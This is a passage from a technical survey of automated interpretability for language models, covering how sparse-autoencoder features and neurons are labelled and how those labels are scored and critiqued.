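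OpenAI also adopted SAEs. Gao and colleagues, whose co-authors included Jeff Wu and Jan Leike, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They considered OpenAI's 2023 score too lenient on broad labels and wanted a stricter test. Using GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so they used explanations made of short token patterns with wildcards. A program builds each pattern by trimming a passage to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then checking which of the remaining tokens it can replace. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its predicted firings that were real) and a recall of 0.56 (the share of real firings that it predicted). Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. In GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more features and fewer active at once were generally the easiest to explain this way. The method suits features that depend on particular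 tokens, but it cannot express abstract concepts.

### EleutherAI's pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) made the largest changes to how researchers write and test labels. The EleutherAI group worked with Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which have about six and five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, respectively.

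The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and records when each feature fires. For each feature, it then gives the explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed after each excerpt. The explainer was usually Llama 3.1 70B.

OpenAI's explainer was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared that approach with sampling from the whole range, and the choice could matter a lot for a single feature. One feature fired on words containing "buff". The label based on the top excerpts described the concept of a buffer and scored 0.74 at identifying activating text. The label based on the full range also covered "buff" in the sense of an enthusiast and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For another feature, the top excerpts led to a good label about food and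 leftovers, which scored 0.89, while a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, sampling across activation strengths was slightly better.

To score a label, the pipeline uses 100 excerpts on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. To choose the first 100, it ranks the feature's activations by strength and takes ten excerpts from each tenth of the ranking. It then runs two main tests using a scorer model.

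In detection, the scorer receives the label and five unmarked excerpts, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether these are the tokens on which the feature fires. Random guesses would be right half the time in either test.

Simulation is more demanding because the simulator has to predict a strength for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting strength is unnecessary for features that fire so rarely, because knowing whether a feature is on captures most of the variation. Fuzzing and detection also cost at most a fifth as much, which makes it affordable to test each label on far more text. Their scores match human ratings about as well as simulation scores do. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

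When the tests disagree, the disagreement can help show what is wrong with a label. One label described verbs that link a subject to more information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right kind of word, but 0.43 on detection because such verbs appear almost everywhere. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to identify which part of the address activates the feature.

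The table below has median scores for features and neurons. Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token, which gave the neurons an advantage by making them sparser and easier to label.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features given random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, 131,000 features per layer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 features per layer | 0.73 | 0.70 |
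| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 features per layer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

These accuracies overstate how much the labels help, because guessing alone would score 50%. If the scorer can classify a share p of the excerpts from the label and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. For Gemma's larger dictionary, a detection score of 0.74 gives p = 48%, against 18% for the top 32 neurons. For Llama the figures are 66% and 6%. Labels clearly work better for features than for neurons, but the median Gemma label is still enough to classify only about half of the excerpts.

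Scores were also lower in the first few layers, then stayed level through the rest of the network. In GPT-2 XL, neuron scores fell in later layers, and Cunningham and colleagues saw their features' advantage shrink in later layers too. Paulo and colleagues changed the dictionaries, the scoring and the subject models, any of which may explain the better result. Their result still weakens the idea that later layers are always harder to label.

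### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Overly broad labels were already a known problem with neurons, but labels can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", much like OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

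Suppose a sample contains "stop" 100 times, with 20 after "don't", 10 after "won't" and 70 in other contexts. The broad label has 100% recall and 30% precision, while the narrow label has 67% recall and 100% precision.

Detection can still give the broad label a higher score. If the non-activating excerpts are random, they will rarely contain "stop". A perfect scorer would then score about 1 with the broad label, but 0.83 with the narrow label, which would miss a third of the activating excerpts. If every non-activating excerpt contained "stop" in the wrong context, the broad label would score 0.5 and the narrow one would still score 0.83. The result therefore depends on how hard the non-activating excerpts are to classify, and Paulo and colleagues mostly used random ones. They acknowledge that random excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context.

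They suggest drawing the negative examples from similar features, and cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of labels can't be used to tell similar features apart. In EleutherAI's first tests of fuzzing on GPT-2, scorers were very bad at rejecting wrongly marked excerpts, even though the wrong tokens were random.

### Whether better explainers write better labels

Paulo and colleagues also ran close to a fair test of the claim that labels improve as explainers improve. They kept the features and the scorer the same and changed only who wrote the labels. These are the median scores:

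| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the scores, but using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most capable models of its time, did not raise them further. Providing 60 excerpts instead of 40 barely changed the fuzzing score, from 0.76 to 0.75, and asking Llama to reason step by step left it at 0.76.

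This only partly supports OpenAI's claim. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did, and a year later models matched a person on two of these three tests. But the person didn't score above 0.75 either, which suggests that something other than the explainer limited the scores. One possible cause is that some features have no good short label based on the text that activates them. Some fire on no obvious pattern but clearly affect the output, so the researchers also built a score based on interventions.

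The scorer could also be the limit. When Claude replaced Llama 70B as the scorer for the same labels, the simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the fuzzing score stayed at 0.76. A better explainer may draw finer distinctions that a weaker scorer can't use. Paulo and colleagues had also tuned their prompts for Llama, and the human labelled only 100 features. The models in the table date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the plateau has been shown only for that generation. Explainers that run experiments, as OpenAI wanted in 2023, might also get past a limit that comes from reading 40 excerpts.

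### Features that split and absorb one another

The designer of an SAE chooses how many features it has, and that choice affects what the features mean. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

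Splitting can reveal real structure. The model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token after a lone digit can't begin with another digit. The digit feature, which looked redundant at first, helps the model use this fact. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a larger one, in which case the exact number of features matters less.

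Which features need explaining depends on the dictionary. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts, so the labels have to be very specific to tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a natural balance between accuracy and sparsity but found a smooth trade-off, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAE features.

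The sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Let u be the direction for "begins with S" and v the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On "short", the activation is u + v. Two features, one along u and one along v, can reconstruct this with outputs of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (u + v)/√2 can reconstruct it with an output of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training favors the solution with the lower penalty, so the "begins with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

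The label "words that begin with S" would then correctly predict whether the feature fires on almost every word except "short", and random test excerpts would seldom reveal the exception. The Arabic feature similarly fails to fire on "al-". Such a gap would matter much more in a feature for deceptive statements.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Dictionaries also lack features for some concepts that the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. By the paper's estimate, a dictionary would need around a billion working features to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, because nearly two-thirds of its 34 million entries never fired in a sample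 of 10 million tokens. A missing feature doesn't prove that the information is missing, since several broader features can together identify a concept.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers test how much this matters by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and letting the model continue. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40. This is a large loss from changing a single layer.

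Other figures look better, partly because of the measure used. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on a similar measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations. But deleting the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the damage in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

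They also found that larger subject models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding features reduces the error more slowly in these models. This is a milder form of the problem OpenAI had with neurons in larger models.

Good labels therefore don't guarantee a good account of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate questions. A stricter test would run the model on activations predicted from the labels alone, so that wrong labels and missing features would both visibly worsen its performance. Bricken and colleagues proposed this in 2023 but judged that the simple version would require too much computation, because a language model would have to simulate every feature on every token.

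## Whether labels describe what a unit does

A label can predict when a unit fires without describing what the firing does. Bills and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods and could either prompt a capital letter or count sentences. The label "fires on periods" would fit both cases. Simulation and detection can't distinguish them, because both tests compare the label only with the neuron's activations.

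Two neurons with the same input weights w and different output weights v fire on the same tokens, so the same label gets the same score for both. But whether a neuron makes a model more likely to deceive people also depends on v.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and sorted some of their neurons by what they do. Some neurons make the next token more or less likely to come from a certain set. Others change how uncertain the prediction is, or deactivate attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A label based on text excerpts would miss these effects, some of which have nothing to do with particular words.

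### The ablation score

OpenAI did have a score that took the model's output into account. It runs GPT-2 on the same text with the neuron's real activations, with the simulated ones, and with the neuron's average activation on every token:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated, real) / D(average, real)

Here D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities in two of these runs, averaged over all the tokens. For probabilities p and q,

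JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Each of the two sums is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if no token has a nonzero probability in both.

Suppose a neuron labeled "punctuation" fires on periods but not on commas. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the next token can only be "The" or "and".

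| | After a period | After a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Average activation | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Probability of "The", real | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "The", simulated | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "The", average | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Divergence, simulated from real | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| Divergence, average from real | 0.102 | 0.010 |

For the period, the average activation gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while the real ones are 0.9 and 0.1. The midpoints are 0.7 and 0.3, the two KL divergences are 0.116 and 0.087, and half their sum is 0.102. On the period alone, the label would score 1 − 0.010/0.102 ≈ 0.90. The false alarm on the comma cancels this out. Over the two tokens, the label and the average activation both have a mean divergence of 0.056, so the label scores 0, no better than assuming that the neuron always outputs its average.

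Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but OpenAI mostly used correlation scoring because ablation requires extra runs of the subject model for each explanation.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives some support for using correlation as a substitute for the ablation score. It reports a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores in an image classifier. If the relationship is close to a simple square, a label with half the correlation has about a quarter of the ablation score. Correlation would then rank labels in about the right order but make the weak ones look better than they are. According to Oikarinen and Weng, OpenAI found that most of its explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text. In the image classifier, three older labelling methods averaged 0.02 or less, while Oikarinen and Weng's method,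 which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, reached 0.07.

One reason may be that explainers usually work from the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in the classifier to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The results may differ for language models, but OpenAI's explainer also used a tiny set of the excerpts with the strongest activations.

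Even a perfect ablation score would not show what the period neuron does. The simulator uses the label only to predict activations, so "fires on periods" would score the same whether the neuron prompts capitals or counts sentences. Mistakes that change the model's output lower the score more, but the score doesn't measure whether a claim about the neuron's effect is correct.

### Taking the explanations literally

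In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues treated each of OpenAI's explanations as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the explanation and on nothing else. They tested only OpenAI's best results, using 300 neurons chosen at random from those with scores of at least 0.8.

To test whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its explanation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each one. To test whether the neuron fires only on such text, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which it fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

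On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the text on which the neurons fired. Explanations about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The correlation between OpenAI's score and the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. A weak correlation is expected when every score lies between 0.8 and 1, but it gives no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

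The neuron explained as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to fire on some days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded similarly to words like "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that missed some of a neuron's firing, and at least six had missed antonyms. In most cases, the neuron also fired on an unrelated but coherent concept, as one would expect if the explainer had found only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron.

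This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing and gives a rare example of a concept as much weight as a common one. OpenAI's correlation depends mostly on strong activations. Some of the missed firings may have been too weak to matter individually, but if GPT-2's neurons are like those in the image classifier, the weaker activations together account for much of a neuron's effect.

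### Swapping activations between prompts

The same researchers also tested whether a neuron's effect on the output matches its explanation. They started with tasks that depend on a concept and that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb tense, and matching a pronoun to a name.

In the capital task, the test runs the model on two countries, such as Canada and France, and copies the activations of selected neurons from the France run into the Canada run. If those neurons carry the location, the model should then answer "Paris" in the Canada run. Each task has 256 pairs, and the score is the percentage of pairs for which the answer changes in this way.

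Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. They therefore compared groups of neurons, chosen in three ways:

- by how highly OpenAI had scored an explanation that mentions the concept
- at random
- by how well the neurons' activations separated the concept's tokens from other tokens

The groups chosen by explanation did about as well as the random ones on most tasks. They did better than random for numbers, but still far worse than the groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best separated the tokens produced 80% of the layer's effect. That is 1,280 neurons, far more than one per concept.

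The third method had an advantage because it chose neurons using the test sentences. But it showed that some neurons in the layer did matter for the task, and OpenAI's explanations mostly did not identify them. Using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would usually have worked about as well as picking at random.

### What a defender can reply

OpenAI never claimed that its explanations described neurons' effects. A neuron that fires on place names might contribute to something other than recalling capitals, so failing a test on capitals would not make its label wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that a neuron might succeed on a task they didn't try, but they argue that each failure should reduce confidence in the explanation. Hundreds of neurons may also carry the same information, in which case changing one will do little even if its label is accurate.

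These replies don't apply to precision and recall, which measure how well an explanation predicts when a neuron fires. A defender could object instead that the test applies too strict an interpretation to loose language. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that a neuron will fire on question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or just pizza ingredients.

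Huang and colleagues find the explanations vague and suggest writing them in a programming language or some other exact notation. That would make them easier to test but limit what they could express, as with OpenAI's token patterns for features.

The reply about effects seems a fair defence of what OpenAI wrote, but it weakens the case for using the labels in safety work. A label that describes only the input a unit responds to doesn't show whether the unit produces deception or recognises it. The same problem arises with the unit that responds to pictures of guns.

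### Writing labels from the output

Another approach is to write the label from the unit's effects. In an early version of its pipeline, EleutherAI gave the explainer a list of the tokens that a feature promotes as well as the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea more thoroughly, using two methods, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

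The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies this matrix directly to the unit's output direction v, after the model's usual rescaling:

scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

An explainer then writes a label based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, sets the unit to a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. This measures the unit's actual effect on the scores, including the effect of later layers.

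The text that activates a feature can leave out part of what the feature does. For example, one feature fires mostly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with the usual kind, which are based on text that activates the unit. They tested each label against the input by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. They tested it against the output by amplifying either the unit or one of two random units while the subject model continued open-ended prompts. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third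 of the time.

For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49.2% of the time, TokenChange labels 54.9% and VocabProj labels 56.5%. The best labels that combined inputs and outputs passed about 66% of the time. Corrected for guessing, as with the detection scores, these rates imply that the judge recognised 24% of the labels based on activating text, 35% of the VocabProj labels and about 49% of the best combined labels.

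The combined labels roughly doubled the share that the judge could match to an effect, but half still failed. Results were worse for neurons and features in MLP layers, where the best scores were between 45% and 50%, or 18% to 25% after the same correction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these units are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually.

The usual labels did better on the input test, and combining them with output information generally improved scores on that test too. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating text passed it 86% of the time. The test is lenient. A neuron nearly always outputs some number, so even a random label would pass about half the time, and a score much higher than those in earlier studies doesn't necessarily mean the labels are better.

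Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output label was more general. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relationship.

Output labels can also cover features that never fire in the sample text, for which the usual explainer has no examples to work from. Using the promoted and suppressed tokens, the researchers wrote prompts for 1,850 of these "dead" features and activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. However, each feature got about 1,600 prompts, and most of the successful activations came from prompts with just one ordinary token after the start-of-text marker, which weakens the result as evidence for the labels.

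These methods would help with only one of the two possibilities in the period example. VocabProj should list capitalised words if the neuron prompts a capital letter, but if the neuron counts sentences, later layers use its output and the promoted tokens may mean nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that features without a natural expression in words, such as those that track position, are hard to describe this way. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, where more layers remain to transform a unit's output before it affects the prediction.

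### Scoring an intervention

EleutherAI's pipeline includes a score for the effect itself. To write the label, an explainer sees which tokens became more likely when the researchers amplified a feature on ten prompts. To score it, Paulo and colleagues have the subject model continue 30 other prompts with and without the intervention. A scorer model reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the label as a description of what the text has too much of:

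S = average of ln p(label | text with intervention) − average of ln p(label | text without it)

If the intervention raises the label's probability from 1% to 5%, the difference in log probability is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. A stronger intervention changes the text more and would tend to score higher, so the researchers adjust the strength for each feature until the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention reaches a set value.

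In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features scored higher with their own labels than with labels shuffled among features, and higher than features from a randomly initialised sparse autoencoder (SAE). The score therefore reflects something that the SAE learned and that the labels describe. But it has no fixed maximum, so it doesn't show what percentage of features have a good label.

The main finding was that features whose input-based labels had lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects. One feature in this layer scored only 0.6 on detection and had no simple description in terms of input, but amplifying it made the model write words about reputation. Some of the units that looked unexplainable in earlier tests may therefore have had simple effects that nobody had looked for.

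Paulo and colleagues also argue that output labels should work better for more capable subject models. A label for what activates a feature has to approximate all the computation leading up to it, which may become very complex, while the feature's effect on the output could stay simple. This would help with the decline OpenAI saw in larger models. So far the argument works best in later layers, where scores were higher. Scores were small for all features in early layers, where a feature's effect passes through many more steps before it reaches the output.

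Researchers have since accepted that labels should be tested against both a unit's inputs and its effect on the output. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls tests of a label's predicted effect on the output the most rigorous, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports separate input and output scores. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) treats it as established that labels based on activations can fail causal tests, and cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that high input and output scores rarely occur in the same feature. If that holds generally, most features with a good input label will have effects that are hard to describe, and labelling every feature by its inputs would leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

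## Whether the scores measure understanding

A high score shows that a label helped to predict a unit's activity on one particular test. Researchers often also treat it as evidence that the unit represents a concept the model learned and that the label names that concept. One way to check this is with a null baseline, which runs the same procedure where there is nothing learned to find. If the scores there are barely any lower, the original scores are not evidence of learning.

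*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and even causal tests, can produce equally plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

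### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on several random versions of it. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. A third version was the model before training. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which a feature fires.

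In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could still produce low scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that the same token had a different vector every time, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

A random network can score well because it still passes on information about the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concepts, mostly zeros, and D mixes them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This still contains all the concepts in a different mixture, and an SAE can separate them again. It might find a feature that fires on "copper". The label "the word 'copper'" would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

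To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a feature, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as it should if features there respond to more abstract things, but in the random models it stayed low. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the noise control also had a high one.

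The result doesn't extend to smaller models, where the trained versions scored clearly higher. Bricken and colleagues had also found earlier that scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score can't prove that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

### Dictionaries with random parts

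Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data, building each data point from about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, and checked how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

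When all the true features were equally common, TopK, the design that keeps a fixed number of features active for each data point, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

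An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. The recovery rates may not apply to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, while real concepts often appear together. TopK's advantage also disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real activations.

For that part they used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

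- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, but the SAE can still learn when the feature should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the direction can move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a feature responds to stay random, and the SAE learns only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

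GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used the labels to classify 100 excerpts per feature, half of which activated the feature. Accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

The high-scoring baseline was the soft-frozen decoder, which makes this result less damaging to labels than it sounds. A label's score depends on when the feature fires, which the encoder determines, and this baseline leaves the encoder free to learn. The decoder's directions can also change a good deal during training. If a direction starts at the unit vector r, it can end at 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept would reflect a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost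 no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given concept, but a feature can detect a concept without being that closely aligned with it.

The frozen encoder is a better null baseline for labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training clearly helps, but almost a third of features with random response patterns could still get a decent label, which is worrying.

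Tests that intervene on the model have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing an SAE's features could change one fact about a city, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73, the fully trained one 0.72 and the frozen encoder 0.64. In layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished between them. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs".

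### Rare firings and false alarms

Even for a trained model and a trained SAE, a score can misrepresent how well a label would work in practice. Most tests use about as many activating excerpts as non-activating ones, but a feature rarely fires in ordinary text.

Suppose a unit fires on 1 token in 1,000. A scorer using its label catches 90% of the firings and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tokens. On a balanced sample, its accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5%. On a million tokens of ordinary text, it would do this:

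| | Scorer predicts firing | Scorer predicts no firing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unit doesn't fire | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

The scorer flags 50,850 tokens, and only 900 of these, or 1.8%, are real firings. In general, if the unit fires on a share p of tokens, the scorer catches a share R of the firings, and its false-alarm rate is F, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

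A balanced sample sets p to 0.5, which makes the false alarms look unimportant. It also inflates correlation. If the unit and the scorer can each only be on or off, their correlation is 0.85 on the balanced sample and 0.12 on the ordinary text.

The problem is smaller when the scorer judges whole excerpts. If firings are independent, about 3.2% of 32-token excerpts contain at least one, and the same error rates give a precision of 37%. But someone using a label to search for rare behaviour usually wants to know where it occurs, and would have to check many false alarms.

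Small samples can't establish a label's precision on ordinary text. In the example, half of the flagged tokens would be real firings only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.09%. A label with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no errors on 100 non-activating examples, but its precision would be only 8%.

Studies with human raters have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most of these studies show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. This tests whether the label covers those inputs, but not whether it fits weaker activations or whether other inputs that match it activate the neuron.

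Asking three people about every image in a set to estimate the correlation between a neuron and its label would cost about $600 per label. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were also wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1 image in 1,000, a rater with that error rate will produce about 150 false positives for each true positive.

Oikarinen and colleagues used two methods to cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. First, they showed raters mostly images that activate the neuron and that a lightweight image model flagged as possibly containing the concept, then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This needed about 30 times fewer ratings. Second, they combined answers using Bayes' rule. If the prior probability of the concept is 1%, one "yes" from a rater who is wrong 13% of the time raises it to 6%, and three such answers raise it to 75%.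 The study covered vision models, but the sampling method should also suit language models, where most concepts are rare as well.

### Scoring well without the label

Another problem is how researchers build the test excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that simple rules can score highly without using either the label or the text.

Chen looked at fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels and scores for SAE features. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the site used 17-token excerpts cut around the strongest activation. That activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating excerpts, while the marked tokens in non-activating excerpts almost never included the middle one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, giving equal weight to the two kinds of excerpt. The language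 models that used the labels were right 83.8% of the time. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, because non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were spread at random, the middle-token rule would score 88.0%. The counting rule's score doesn't depend on where the marks fall.

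EleutherAI's current software no longer centres excerpts by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating excerpt, and a rule based on that position scores 97.8%. Its sampling method also makes the test excerpts overlap with the explainer's examples, so the explainer had already been given 10 of the 50 test excerpts for each feature.

OpenAI's neuron data from 2023 has a similar flaw, because it lists each neuron's five strongest excerpts before the random ones. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts constant activity in the first five excerpts and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. As a rough illustration, suppose strong excerpts make up half of the text, and the neuron fires with equal strength on a tenth of their tokens and nowhere else. The rule then scores √(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.23 without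 identifying which tokens activate the neuron. GPT-4 didn't know the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 requires little information.

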